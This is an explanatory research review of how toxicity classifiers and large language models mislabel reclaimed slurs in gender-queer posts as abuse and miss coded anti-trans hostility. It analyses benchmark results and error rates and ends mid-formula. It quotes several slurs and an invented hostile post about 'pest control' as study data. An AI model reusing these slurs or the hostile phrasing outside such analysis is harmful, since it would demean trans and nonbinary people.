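# How large language models misread gender-queer in-group language and coded hostility in content moderation

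## What must a moderation system tell apart?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms leave much of this work to software, which now includes large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such software makes two opposite mistakes with posts by and about gender-queer people (people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and nonbinary people). It flags friendly talk as abuse, and it misses abuse that contains no abusive word.

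Three invented posts show the difficulty.

- "Proud tranny, terrible cook. Dinner at mine on Friday." (a trans woman, to her friends)
- "Trans guy, 34, and I have just repotted forty tomato plants. Best weekend of the year." (a trans man, on a gardening forum)
- "There's a trans flag up in the flat across the road. Somebody call pest control." (a neighbour)

A system that goes by vocabulary will flag the friendly dinner invitation because it contains a slur, and pass the hostile pest-control post because it contains none. It will probably make a milder mistake with the tomato post, labeling supportive speech as neutral.

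Whether "neutral" is wrong for the tomato post depends on the labels in use. In *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*, Leitner, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) sorted videos into pro-trans, anti-trans and neutral. Their pro-trans class includes videos of people who identify themselves as trans while enjoying a hobby or a fan community, and they reserved "neutral" for content unrelated to trans people. If the only decision is whether to remove a post, the tomato post stays up under either label. The mistake matters when someone uses the labels to measure how people talk about trans lives or to choose which posts to promote.

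### Words that change with the speaker

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) defines a slur's in-group as the people its neutral equivalent names, and its out-group as everyone else. The in-group for "dyke" is lesbians. Membership therefore depends on the slur. A straight trans man is in-group for "tranny" but out-group for "dyke".

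In-group language includes mock insults as well as slurs. Many trans and nonbinary communities trade such insults to build solidarity, without ill will. For example, in a tweet that Dorn and colleagues collected, someone back from six drag events in seven days demanded a break and wanted "none of you cross dressers" to talk to them. Without context, a reader would see an insult to a minority rather than a complaint among friends about being tired.

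Reclamation is the special case in which members of a group take over a word that others coined to insult them. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, quotes the philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt, who describes it as "an oppressed group repurposing language to its own ends". The standard example is "queer", once an insult and now a label that many people choose for themselves. Dorn and colleagues explain that a slur both sorts a person into a group and expresses an attitude to that group. Reclamation replaces only the attitude. "Dyke" has been reclaimed less fully than "queer", and members of the same group differ over a given word with age, identity and their history with it.

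Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who wrote it, so a moderator often needs to know the author's identity. The text sometimes indicates this, as in "Proud tranny, terrible cook," which is hard to read as anything but a self-description. But many posts give no clue to their author, and some authors conceal that they are trans for their own safety, so a platform can't solve this by asking everyone to declare an identity. Even when the author is known to be outside the group, a slur may not be an attack, since people also quote slurs or discuss them.

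Dog whistles, by contrast, express a hostile meaning in harmless words. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) defines them as expressions that convey one meaning to a broad audience and another, often hateful, to a narrow one. Its main example is "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". The speaker can always claim to have intended only the literal meaning.

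The pest-control post is an example of coded hostility, which is hostile speech that avoids slurs and open threats and relies on what the reader already knows. Here the reader has to know what the flag stands for and that pest control kills vermin. Dog whistles are a narrower class, and the post is not a dog whistle in this sense because most readers would understand it. Some phrases are much harder to classify. Mendelsohn and colleagues list "sex-based rights" as a transphobic dog whistle, while people with gender-critical views, who hold that sex is fixed and should sometimes take priority over gender identity, use it for a position they defend openly. Annotators disagree about such phrases, which limits what any test of a moderation system can show.

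### Score and threshold, or policy and label

Toxicity classifiers, the older kind of moderation software, are models trained only to score text for harm. Their developers collect comments, pay people to label them and train a model to predict the labels. The best known is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The model scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

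A moderation system can act on a score only after somebody sets a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes commenting software with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the commenter, who may rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a human moderator.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective scores a short text without its sender, its target or the surrounding conversation, so identical words get identical scores whoever wrote them. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, so a score is not a probability in the everyday sense.

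Raising the threshold spares more harmless posts but lets more hostile ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither changes the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives the dinner invitation 0.9 and the pest-control post 0.2 (invented figures). Any threshold low enough to catch the pest-control post also flags the dinner invitation, so flagging only the pest-control post requires a model that scores it higher than the invitation.

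An LLM moderator receives the rules as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that work this way. The developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier gets no policy and has to infer the rule from labelled examples. Developers must retrain the classifier to change the rule, whereas with an LLM moderator they can edit the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) shows two versions of this approach, one in which the prompt contains only the policy and the post, and another that adds sample posts that do and do not break the rules. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model gets instructions but no examples.

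Moderation policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policies of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in those of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as a single string that joins an instruction, a policy and the content. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, in the simplest case "violation" and "non-violation", so a platform can set a threshold here too. The paper's sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, which is the kind of context Perspective leaves out. For the dinner invitation, a biography reading "trans woman, Leeds" could be enough to decide the label, if the model makes good use of it.

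OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-based reasoning models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all content. For some subjects, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the content it flags to the reasoning model. If a platform did the same for hate speech, the classifier might miss the pest-control post, which would then never reach the model best able to interpret it.

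### Counting the errors

Suppose a system reviews 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hostile and 800 are harmless. It flags 240 posts, including 160 of the hostile ones and 80 of the harmless ones. Four measures describe the result.

Recall is the share of hostile posts that the system flags, 160 of 200, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 80 of 800, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hostile, 160 of 240, or 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

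F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system with high recall and terrible precision can't get a good F1.

Suppose the same system, with the same recall and false positive rate, now reviews 1,000 posts of which only 20 are hostile.

| | 200 hostile posts in 1,000 | 20 hostile posts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
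| Hostile, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Hostile, passed | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Harmless, passed | 720 | 882 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The system has not got worse at judging either kind of post. But 10% of 980 harmless posts is a much larger number than 80% of 20 hostile ones, and about six in seven flags are now mistakes. If *p* is the share of hostile posts, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

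precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

and precision falls as *p* falls. To get back to a precision of 0.67 with 20 hostile posts in 1,000, the system would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

The second column is closer to ordinary traffic. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% unsafe, a category that includes pornography and gore as well as hate. The best model they tried, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.60. With the same policy, it had a precision of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.92 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled, of which the researchers judged 83.7% unsafe. The rarity of unsafe posts in the random sample doesn't fully explain the gap, because recall also differed (0.67 against 0.97).

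The higher F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because a rule that flags everything would score 0.91 on the posts Bluesky had already labelled. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged under 2% of the harmless posts in the random sample but roughly two thirds of those in the labelled set, presumably because the latter were borderline cases. F1 scores from different collections are therefore comparable only if the mix of posts is similar.

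An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for people who use reclaimed slurs. Suppose 20 of the 800 harmless posts in the first column contain a reclaimed slur, and 18 of those 20 are among the 80 the system flagged. The false positive rate for these posts is 90%, even though the rate for the whole collection is still 10%. A researcher finds this only by counting the posts with reclaimed slurs separately.

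With more than two labels, each label has its own recall and precision. If a model labels the tomato post and others like it "neutral", recall for the supportive class and precision for the neutral class both fall, but the false positive rate for hostility does not change.

### What the errors cost

Wrongful removals and missed hostility affect the same people, so a platform can't help them just by making its filter stricter or more lenient.

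In May 2024 a queer, trans drag performer posted a video of a show on Instagram and called themselves a "faggy martyr" in the caption. Meta removed the post, although its rules allow slurs that people apply to themselves in an expressly positive way. In an appeal recorded in *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the performer said the word was a joyous self-description and the post helped them book more shows. Meta restored the post only after the Board brought the appeal to its attention. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) acknowledges five more wrongful removals of slurs in self-referential or positive contexts, one of them a podcast clip in which a transgender drag queen describes herself. The Oversight Board has called over-moderation of persecuted minorities "a serious and widespread threat to their freedom of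 expression". Over-moderation also does social harm because, as Dorn and colleagues note, online spaces are often vital to the health and well-being of gender-queer people who find little support nearby.

The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* describes a real case, similar to the pest-control post, in which moderation let hostility through. In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland published a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning". The post contained no listed slur. The user's biography read "I am a transphobe". Eleven people reported the post twelve times. Meta's automated systems closed ten of those reports and sent the other two to human reviewers, who both found no violation, so the failure was human as well as automated. Meta took the post down after the Board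 selected the case. The Board concluded that the post urged trans people to kill themselves, had created an atmosphere of intimidation and exclusion, and could have contributed to physical harm.

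## How often do models flag reclaimed slurs as harmful?

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) provided early evidence in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, which used Perspective to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective did not account for social context. It gave high scores to language that usually sounds offensive but meant something else in LGBTQ conversation, including mock rudeness used to cope with hostility.

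The number of harmless tweets a moderation system would remove depends on its threshold and on how a human reader interprets each tweet, so we can't work it out from an account's toxicity level alone.

A later, larger study, *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2023), collected almost 3.9 million tweets from 4,051 Twitter users who listed pronouns in their profiles and scored the tweets with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Detoxify gave scores above 0.9 to 2.4% of tweets from "she" users, 2.8% from "he" users and 5.9% from "he/they/xe" users, the highest share of the eight pronoun groups. The paper's text contradicts its table by putting every group below 1%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Swearing doesn't explain the difference, since about 17% of tweets from "she" and "he" users contained profanity,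 compared with 14% from "he/they/xe" users.

Some of the high scores were plainly wrong, such as the 0.998 given to a nonbinary user's complaint about ladybugs and cockroaches. But nobody labelled the tweets for harm, so the study can't show whether the classifier was biased or people really wrote different things. The study presents bias against queer dialect only as a hypothesis, and testing it requires posts that people have judged individually.

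### How QueerReclaimLex works

Dorn and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such posts called QueerReclaimLex. They started with about 3 million tweets by people with nonbinary pronouns in their profiles and looked for tweets that used a slur, possibly without contempt, and that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. Replacing the slur with a blank gave them 109 templates.

They then filled each blank with eight words in turn. Five refer to gender ("tranny", "femboy", "sissy", "shemale" and "transvestite") and three mainly to sexuality ("queer", "fag" and "dyke"). They also wanted to include insults aimed at nonbinary people and at people assigned female at birth, but most didn't fit the templates' grammar.

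This design lets researchers compare two posts that differ only in the slur, but it makes some of the posts odd. For example, one template complains about whoever names exercises such as "[SLUR] squats", which fits "sissy", since the sissy squat is a real exercise, but not "dyke".

The Detoxify filter matters more because it fills the dataset with posts based on tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. The error rates below therefore describe hard cases. A random sample of reclaimed slurs would probably produce lower rates, certainly for Detoxify and perhaps for Perspective, since Detoxify was trained on data released by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw.

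Six transgender and nonbinary annotators were recruited through Queer in AI, and two of them judged each post. They decided whether the post would be harmful if written by an in-group author, whether it would be harmful if written by an out-group author, and whether the text implied that the author was in-group. They rated harm as 0 (harmless), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (harmful). Of the four annotators who described themselves in a survey, all identified with the word "queer", two with "dyke", two with "fag" and one with "tranny", so at least some of them were judging words for groups they did not belong to.

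The annotators judged 15.5% of posts harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was out-group. Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm they used. It counts a post by anyone as harmful if the post puts someone in reasonable fear of injury or defends an oppressive system such as sexism. Nine further grounds, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, apply only to out-group authors. The templates also came from gender-queer people's own tweets, many of which would sound very different coming from an outsider.

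The annotators still judged some posts by in-group authors harmful, especially when the author applied the slur to someone else. They were more lenient toward out-group authors who quoted a slur, recalled hearing one or discussed the word itself.

Two annotators gave the same answer for 83% of posts when they imagined an in-group author, and for 69.5% when they imagined an outsider. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 posts on which one annotator had answered 0 and the other 1. They tested the models on 752 posts with in-group labels and 641 with out-group labels. This test is easier than real moderation because moderators can't set aside the posts that people disagree about.

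### Five models and three prompts

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, and Mistral 7B. The classifiers received only the post, while the LLMs received one of three prompts and returned a harm score between 0 and 1.

- The plain prompt contained the task, the definition of harm, an explanation of in-group and out-group, and the post. It was a zero-shot test.
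- The identity prompt added a sentence stating whether an in-group or an out-group member had written the post.
- The third prompt added four worked examples to the identity statement, each with an author's identity, a tweet, a harm score and an explanation. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, because the examples lay out the reasoning step by step.

In one worked example, a trans author describes an old woman who didn't want to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" was serving her. The example gets a score of 0, with the explanation that a trans person does no harm by recounting a time when someone called them a slur.

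The table gives the results, with "harmful" as the class to detect.

| Model and prompt | In-group precision | In-group recall | In-group F1 | Out-group precision | Out-group recall | Out-group F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Perspective | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
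| GPT-3.5, identity | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2, plain | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 2, identity | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, plain | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
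| Mistral, identity | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

With the plain prompt, 82 of every 100 in-group posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless. For every model and prompt, at least 60 of every 100 flags on in-group posts were wrong. The systems also missed many posts that would be harmful if an outsider wrote them. GPT-3.5 missed 36% of these, and Perspective missed 72%. The two errors occur together here because a system that has no information about the author has to score a post the same way whether an in-group member or an outsider wrote it.

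Of the out-group posts, 82.4% were harmful, so flagging every one would give a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.90, higher than any model reached. LLaMA 2 flagged far more posts when the identity prompt named an outsider as the author, but its precision on out-group posts with that prompt was 0.79, so the posts it flagged were no more likely to be harmful than posts picked at random.

Identity information and examples helped with in-group posts. GPT-3.5's in-group F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.47, but with worked examples it missed more harmful posts by out-group authors, and its out-group recall fell from 0.80 with the identity prompt to 0.53. LLaMA 2 with examples had the best balance. The paper's results table does not show the average 19.8% fall in F1 that its discussion reports for prompts stating that the author was in-group. In the table, F1 rose for GPT-3.5 and barely changed for the other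 two models.

### Posts that show who wrote them

Some posts make their author's identity fairly clear. For example, one template begins "Not all [SLUR]s do coding and stuff" and goes on to talk about "us". Both annotators agreed that the text implied an in-group author in 464 posts. The F1 scores were far worse on these posts, and the best was 0.24, for Mistral with identity and examples. Dorn and colleagues call this result striking, and it is the one that outsiders repeat. Cohen (2024), in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the University of Southern California, where the researchers work, reported that in some cases the models "were right less than 24% of the time".

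In this case, however, F1 is very different from the share of correct answers. Dorn and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but their figures imply approximate ones. Every recall value for these 464 posts is a multiple of 1/15 (0.60 is 9/15, 0.47 is 7/15, 0.93 is 14/15), so the subset almost certainly contained only 15 harmful posts and 449 harmless ones.

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15 harmful posts. Its precision was 0.05, so those 14 made up about 5% of its flags. It therefore flagged about 280 posts, including about 266 of the 449 harmless ones, or 59%. Because the published precision has only two decimal places, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 66%. The last column below uses the same calculation.

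| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 48% |
| Perspective | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5, identity | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 22% |
| LLaMA 2, plain | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 45% |
| LLaMA 2, identity | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 45% |
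| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 15% |
| Mistral, plain | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 28% |
| Mistral, identity | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 11% |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 5% |

The system with the headline F1 of 0.24 wrongly flagged about 21 posts out of 449 and missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones. It was right about 93% of the time, but flagging nothing would have been right 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt was right about 42% of the time and had an F1 of 0.10. F1 mostly obscures the difference between a false-positive rate of 59% and one of 5%, which matters a great deal to the gender-queer people whose posts a platform might remove.

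F1 is very low throughout because harmful posts are very rare in this subset. If half of the posts were harmful and each system kept the same recall and false positive rate, GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt would have an F1 of about 0.74 and Mistral with examples about 0.48, which would reverse their ranking.

The models had lower F1 scores on the subset of posts whose text revealed an in-group author, but their false positive rates were probably no higher there. GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt wrongly flagged 59% of the harmless posts in the subset and probably about 58% of those in the full in-group set. The ​second figure is an estimate. The plain prompt doesn't identify the author, so GPT-3.5 should flag roughly the same share of sentences whether it is compared with the in-group or the out-group labels, and the out-group results imply a share of about 63%. This would mean that about 12% of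 the in-group posts were harmful. If 15.5% were harmful, the false positive rate would be about 81%, which is probably too high. The same method also gives nearly identical rates for the full set and the subset for Detoxify and Mistral.

The models seem to have wrongly flagged posts with clear signs of queer authorship about as often as other in-group posts. This is still a failure, since a phrase like "Not all of us" should make a reader less suspicious. The result supports the paper's more modest claim that the models made little use of such clues, but not the idea that the clues made them harsher.

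The recall figures for the subset need even more caution because it has only 15 harmful posts. Flagging one more or one fewer of them changes recall by nearly seven percentage points. Each template appears with up to eight slurs, so the 15 posts could come from as few as two template sentences.

### Does the choice of slur decide the score?

QueerReclaimLex can also show how much a score depends on the particular slur. Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a harm score from the slur alone:

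score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each *x* equals 1 if the post contains a given slur and 0 otherwise, each β is the amount that slur adds to the score, and ε is the part of the score that the slur doesn't account for. The regression leaves out one slur as the baseline for the others. The main result is R², the share of the variation in scores that the choice of slur accounts for. Because each template appears with the different slurs, a model that judged only the rest of the sentence would have an R² close to 0.

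Which slur a post contained explained at least 19% of the variation in scores from each of the three LLMs with the plain prompt (R² ≥ 0.19), compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels (R² ≤ 0.05). On average, the models gave their highest scores to posts with "fag", "shemale" and "tranny", but most of the variation in their scores still came from something other than the slur.

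R² fell as the prompts added context, and Dorn and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were giving more weight to context. That is plausible, but a model could also get a low R² by following the identity statement mechanically, as LLaMA 2 may have done with out-group posts. The regression also can't show how much the presence of a slur matters, because every post contains one. Measuring that would require running the templates with neutral words such as "gay", which Dorn and colleagues name as future work.

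### Newer models

GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B all date from 2023 or earlier. No published study appears to have run QueerReclaimLex on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the rates above hold for current systems.

The closest thing to an update is a November 2026 audit, which also covers older models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four moderation models, with Perspective as a baseline. Of their 300 posts, 100 contain the n-word, 100 the "f-word" (the anti-gay slur) and 100 the "b-word". None of these is a slur for trans people. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, assuming its author was in-group, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

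Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each model agreed with the majority label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the anti-gay slur, agreement was low throughout and fell below chance for some model families. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both with a prompt that defined the two labels and identified the author as in-group.

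Among the moderation models, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its makers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so this is a poor test of its intended job, but it is a reason for platforms to be cautious about reusing it. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates, almost always as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for their personal characteristics. Friendly use of these words doesn't fit that definition, so the model misapplied an adequate rule.

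These results are not directly comparable with those from QueerReclaimLex. Chance and Chang calculated F1 for detecting reclaimed posts, whereas Dorn and colleagues calculated it for detecting harmful ones. The basic prompt also left out the annotators' assumption that the author was an in-group member. And the audit classed a post as derogatory unless annotators considered it proud or friendly reclamation, so a neutral quotation of a slur could count as abuse. Some of the disagreement may come from these choices.

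Even so, the audit gives reason to doubt that using a newer model is enough to solve the problem. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. As in the older study, the model did better on harmless posts partly because it became more lenient towards all posts. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

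## Which supportive and hostile posts do LLMs fail to recognise?

Every post in QueerReclaimLex contains a slur, so the dataset can't show how models handle the many supportive and hostile posts that contain none. The TikTok study by Leitner and colleagues appears to be the only published test of how well an LLM recognises different kinds of support and hostility towards trans people. Without examples or definitions, Meta's LLaMA 3 recognised 28% of supportive videos and 62% of hostile ones. With both, it recognised 76% of supportive videos and 67% of hostile ones. Leitner and colleagues presented the study at the ACM Web Science Conference in May 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a newer model.

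The researchers started with hashtags that prominent trans people and anti-trans figures used on Twitter, then added others that appeared alongside these on TikTok. The resulting 26 supportive and 41 hostile hashtags led them to 59,860 videos. Many of the hostile hashtags are euphemisms or dog whistles because TikTok often returns no results for explicit slurs. For example, "#ywnbaw" ("you will never be a woman") brought up many videos. The equivalent for men, "#ywnbam", brought up few, and hostility towards trans men was more common under "#savethetomboys".

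The labelled set contains 100 videos drawn at random from each of three groups: those with only supportive hashtags, those with only hostile hashtags and those with both. An annotator judged 160 of the 300 videos supportive, 52 hostile and 88 neutral. Since only 52 videos were judged hostile, at least 48 of the 100 with only hostile hashtags were not, so hashtags are a poor guide to whether a video is hostile.

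LLaMA 3 received only text, which consisted of a transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, followed by the creator's description of the video. The researchers couldn't download 31.7% of the videos in the full collection, so they had only the descriptions for those.

### Nine kinds of support and hostility

The study's taxonomy divides supportive and hostile content into nine sublabels. A post can have several of them or none. The supportive ones are:

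- **Celebration of trans existence**, which covers open celebration of trans life as well as everyday posts like the tomato one.
- **Refutation of anti-trans rhetoric**, which covers replies to hostile people or claims that point out their flaws or the harm they do.
- **Connection to broader liberation**, which covers content that links trans rights to other causes, such as anti-racism, disability justice or reproductive freedom.

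Three of the hostile sublabels describe the target:

- **Transmisogyny** is hostility towards trans women and transfeminine people. The study also includes attacks on the womanhood of cisgender (non-trans) women of colour.
- **Anti-transmasculinity** is hostility towards trans men and transmasculine people, for instance the claim that a "trans cult" has corrupted them.
- **Exorsexism** rests on the idea that a person can only be male or female. Its targets include nonbinary and intersex people.

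The other three describe the source:

- **TERF** stands for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist", a label that most people it is applied to reject. The category covers arguments that transness threatens the liberation and safety of cisgender women.
- **Right-wing** covers appeals to traditional values that present trans people as a threat to the family or the nation.
- **Intracommunity** covers hostility from people who say that they are trans or nonbinary themselves.

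A conservative commentator's attack on trans women would get both the "transmisogyny" and "right-wing" labels. Because some sublabels depend on the source and its typical arguments, the taxonomy counts some gender-critical positions as hostile even though the people who hold them would not accept that description.

The neutral class is only for unrelated content, so every post about trans people has to count as either supportive or hostile. A dry explanation of how to change the name on a passport after transition would presumably count as supportive.

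### Adding examples and definitions

In the zero-shot test, Leitner and colleagues wrote eight prompts that asked LLaMA 3 to label each post anti-trans, pro-trans or neutral, and combined the eight answers. They then took the best-performing prompt and added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant stored text and puts it in the prompt before the model answers.

For the lookup, the software turned each stored example and each new post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. It then added at most three of the most similar examples to the prompt. In the last set-up, the software could also retrieve definitions from the researchers' codebook.

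| Set-up | Supportive precision | Supportive recall | Hostile precision | Hostile recall | Neutral precision | Neutral recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| With examples | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| With examples and definitions | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The zero-shot accuracy of 0.47 is very low. Labelling every post supportive would have been right 53% of the time.

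These rates imply that the zero-shot model labelled about 175 posts neutral, twice the true number, and missed about 116 supportive posts. It labelled 89 to 97 of those supportive posts neutral and 19 to 27 hostile. A platform that removed every post the model labelled hostile would have lost 12% to 17% of the supportive posts.

Examples and definitions mostly stopped the model from confusing supportive and neutral posts. In the last set-up, it labelled only about 10 to 23 supportive posts neutral. But it still labelled 16 to 29 supportive posts hostile, so the error that leads to wrongful removals may be no less common.

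With examples and definitions, the model found 35 hostile posts instead of 32, which raised recall from 0.62 to 0.67, but the number of posts it wrongly called hostile also rose, from about 42 to about 59. These included at least 31 of the 88 neutral posts, compared with 16 to 23 in the zero-shot test. The F1 score for hostility was highest without any additions (0.51, against 0.48 with examples and definitions).

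Leitner and colleagues suggest that some phrases mislead the model because they have two uses. "#protectthechildren", for instance, is an anti-trans dog whistle in some videos and a slogan against child sexual abuse in others. The set of examples may be another cause because it contained supportive and hostile posts but no neutral ones, so the added examples could only point the model away from the neutral label.

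That push explains only part of the improvement on supportive posts, because the model also got better at telling them from the rest. If it had only become more likely to label any post supportive, its false supportive labels should have multiplied too, but they rose only from about 7 to about 12 out of 140 posts.

### Small numbers behind the sublabels

The paper gives the recall and "proportion of sample" for each sublabel, but no counts. The proportions add up to 1.00, so they are shares of all the sublabels, not of the 300 posts. If they were shares of the posts, the 12% for transmisogyny would be 36 posts, and no whole number of correct answers out of 36 gives the published recall of 0.54. With 28 posts, 15, 17 and 19 correct answers give the three published recall figures of 0.54, 0.61 and 0.68.

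The other counts in the table below are reconstructed in the same way, and the largest could be off by a few posts. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reconstructed counts.

| Sublabel | Posts (reconstructed) | Recall, zero-shot | Recall, with examples | Recall, with examples and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebration of trans existence | 97 | 0.38 (0.29–0.48) | 0.61 (0.51–0.70) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) |
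| Refutation of anti-trans rhetoric | 36 | 0.44 (0.30–0.60) | 0.67 (0.50–0.80) | 0.72 (0.56–0.84) |
| Connection to broader liberation | 7 | 0.57 (0.25–0.84) | 0.71 (0.36–0.92) | 0.71 (0.36–0.92) |
| Transmisogyny | 28 | 0.54 (0.36–0.70) | 0.61 (0.42–0.76) | 0.68 (0.49–0.82) |
| Anti-transmasculinity | 17 | 0.53 (0.31–0.74) | 0.41 (0.22–0.64) | 0.65 (0.41–0.83) |
| Exorsexism | 5 | 0.60 (0.23–0.88) | 0.40 (0.12–0.77) | 0.60 (0.23–0.88) |
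| TERF | 5 | 0.80 (0.38–0.96) | 0.60 (0.23–0.88) | 0.80 (0.38–0.96) |
| Right-wing | 34 | 0.65 (0.48–0.79) | 0.59 (0.42–0.74) | 0.71 (0.54–0.83) |
| Intracommunity | 2 | 0.50 (0.09–0.91) | 1.00 (0.34–1.00) | 1.00 (0.34–1.00) |

Recall here is for the main label, so a transmisogyny post counts as found if the model labelled it anti-trans, whether or not the model could have identified the kind of hostility.

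The textbook formula for such intervals doesn't work well with so few posts. In one of the tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The table uses the Wilson interval instead, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for yes-or-no results in small samples. For *k* correct answers out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

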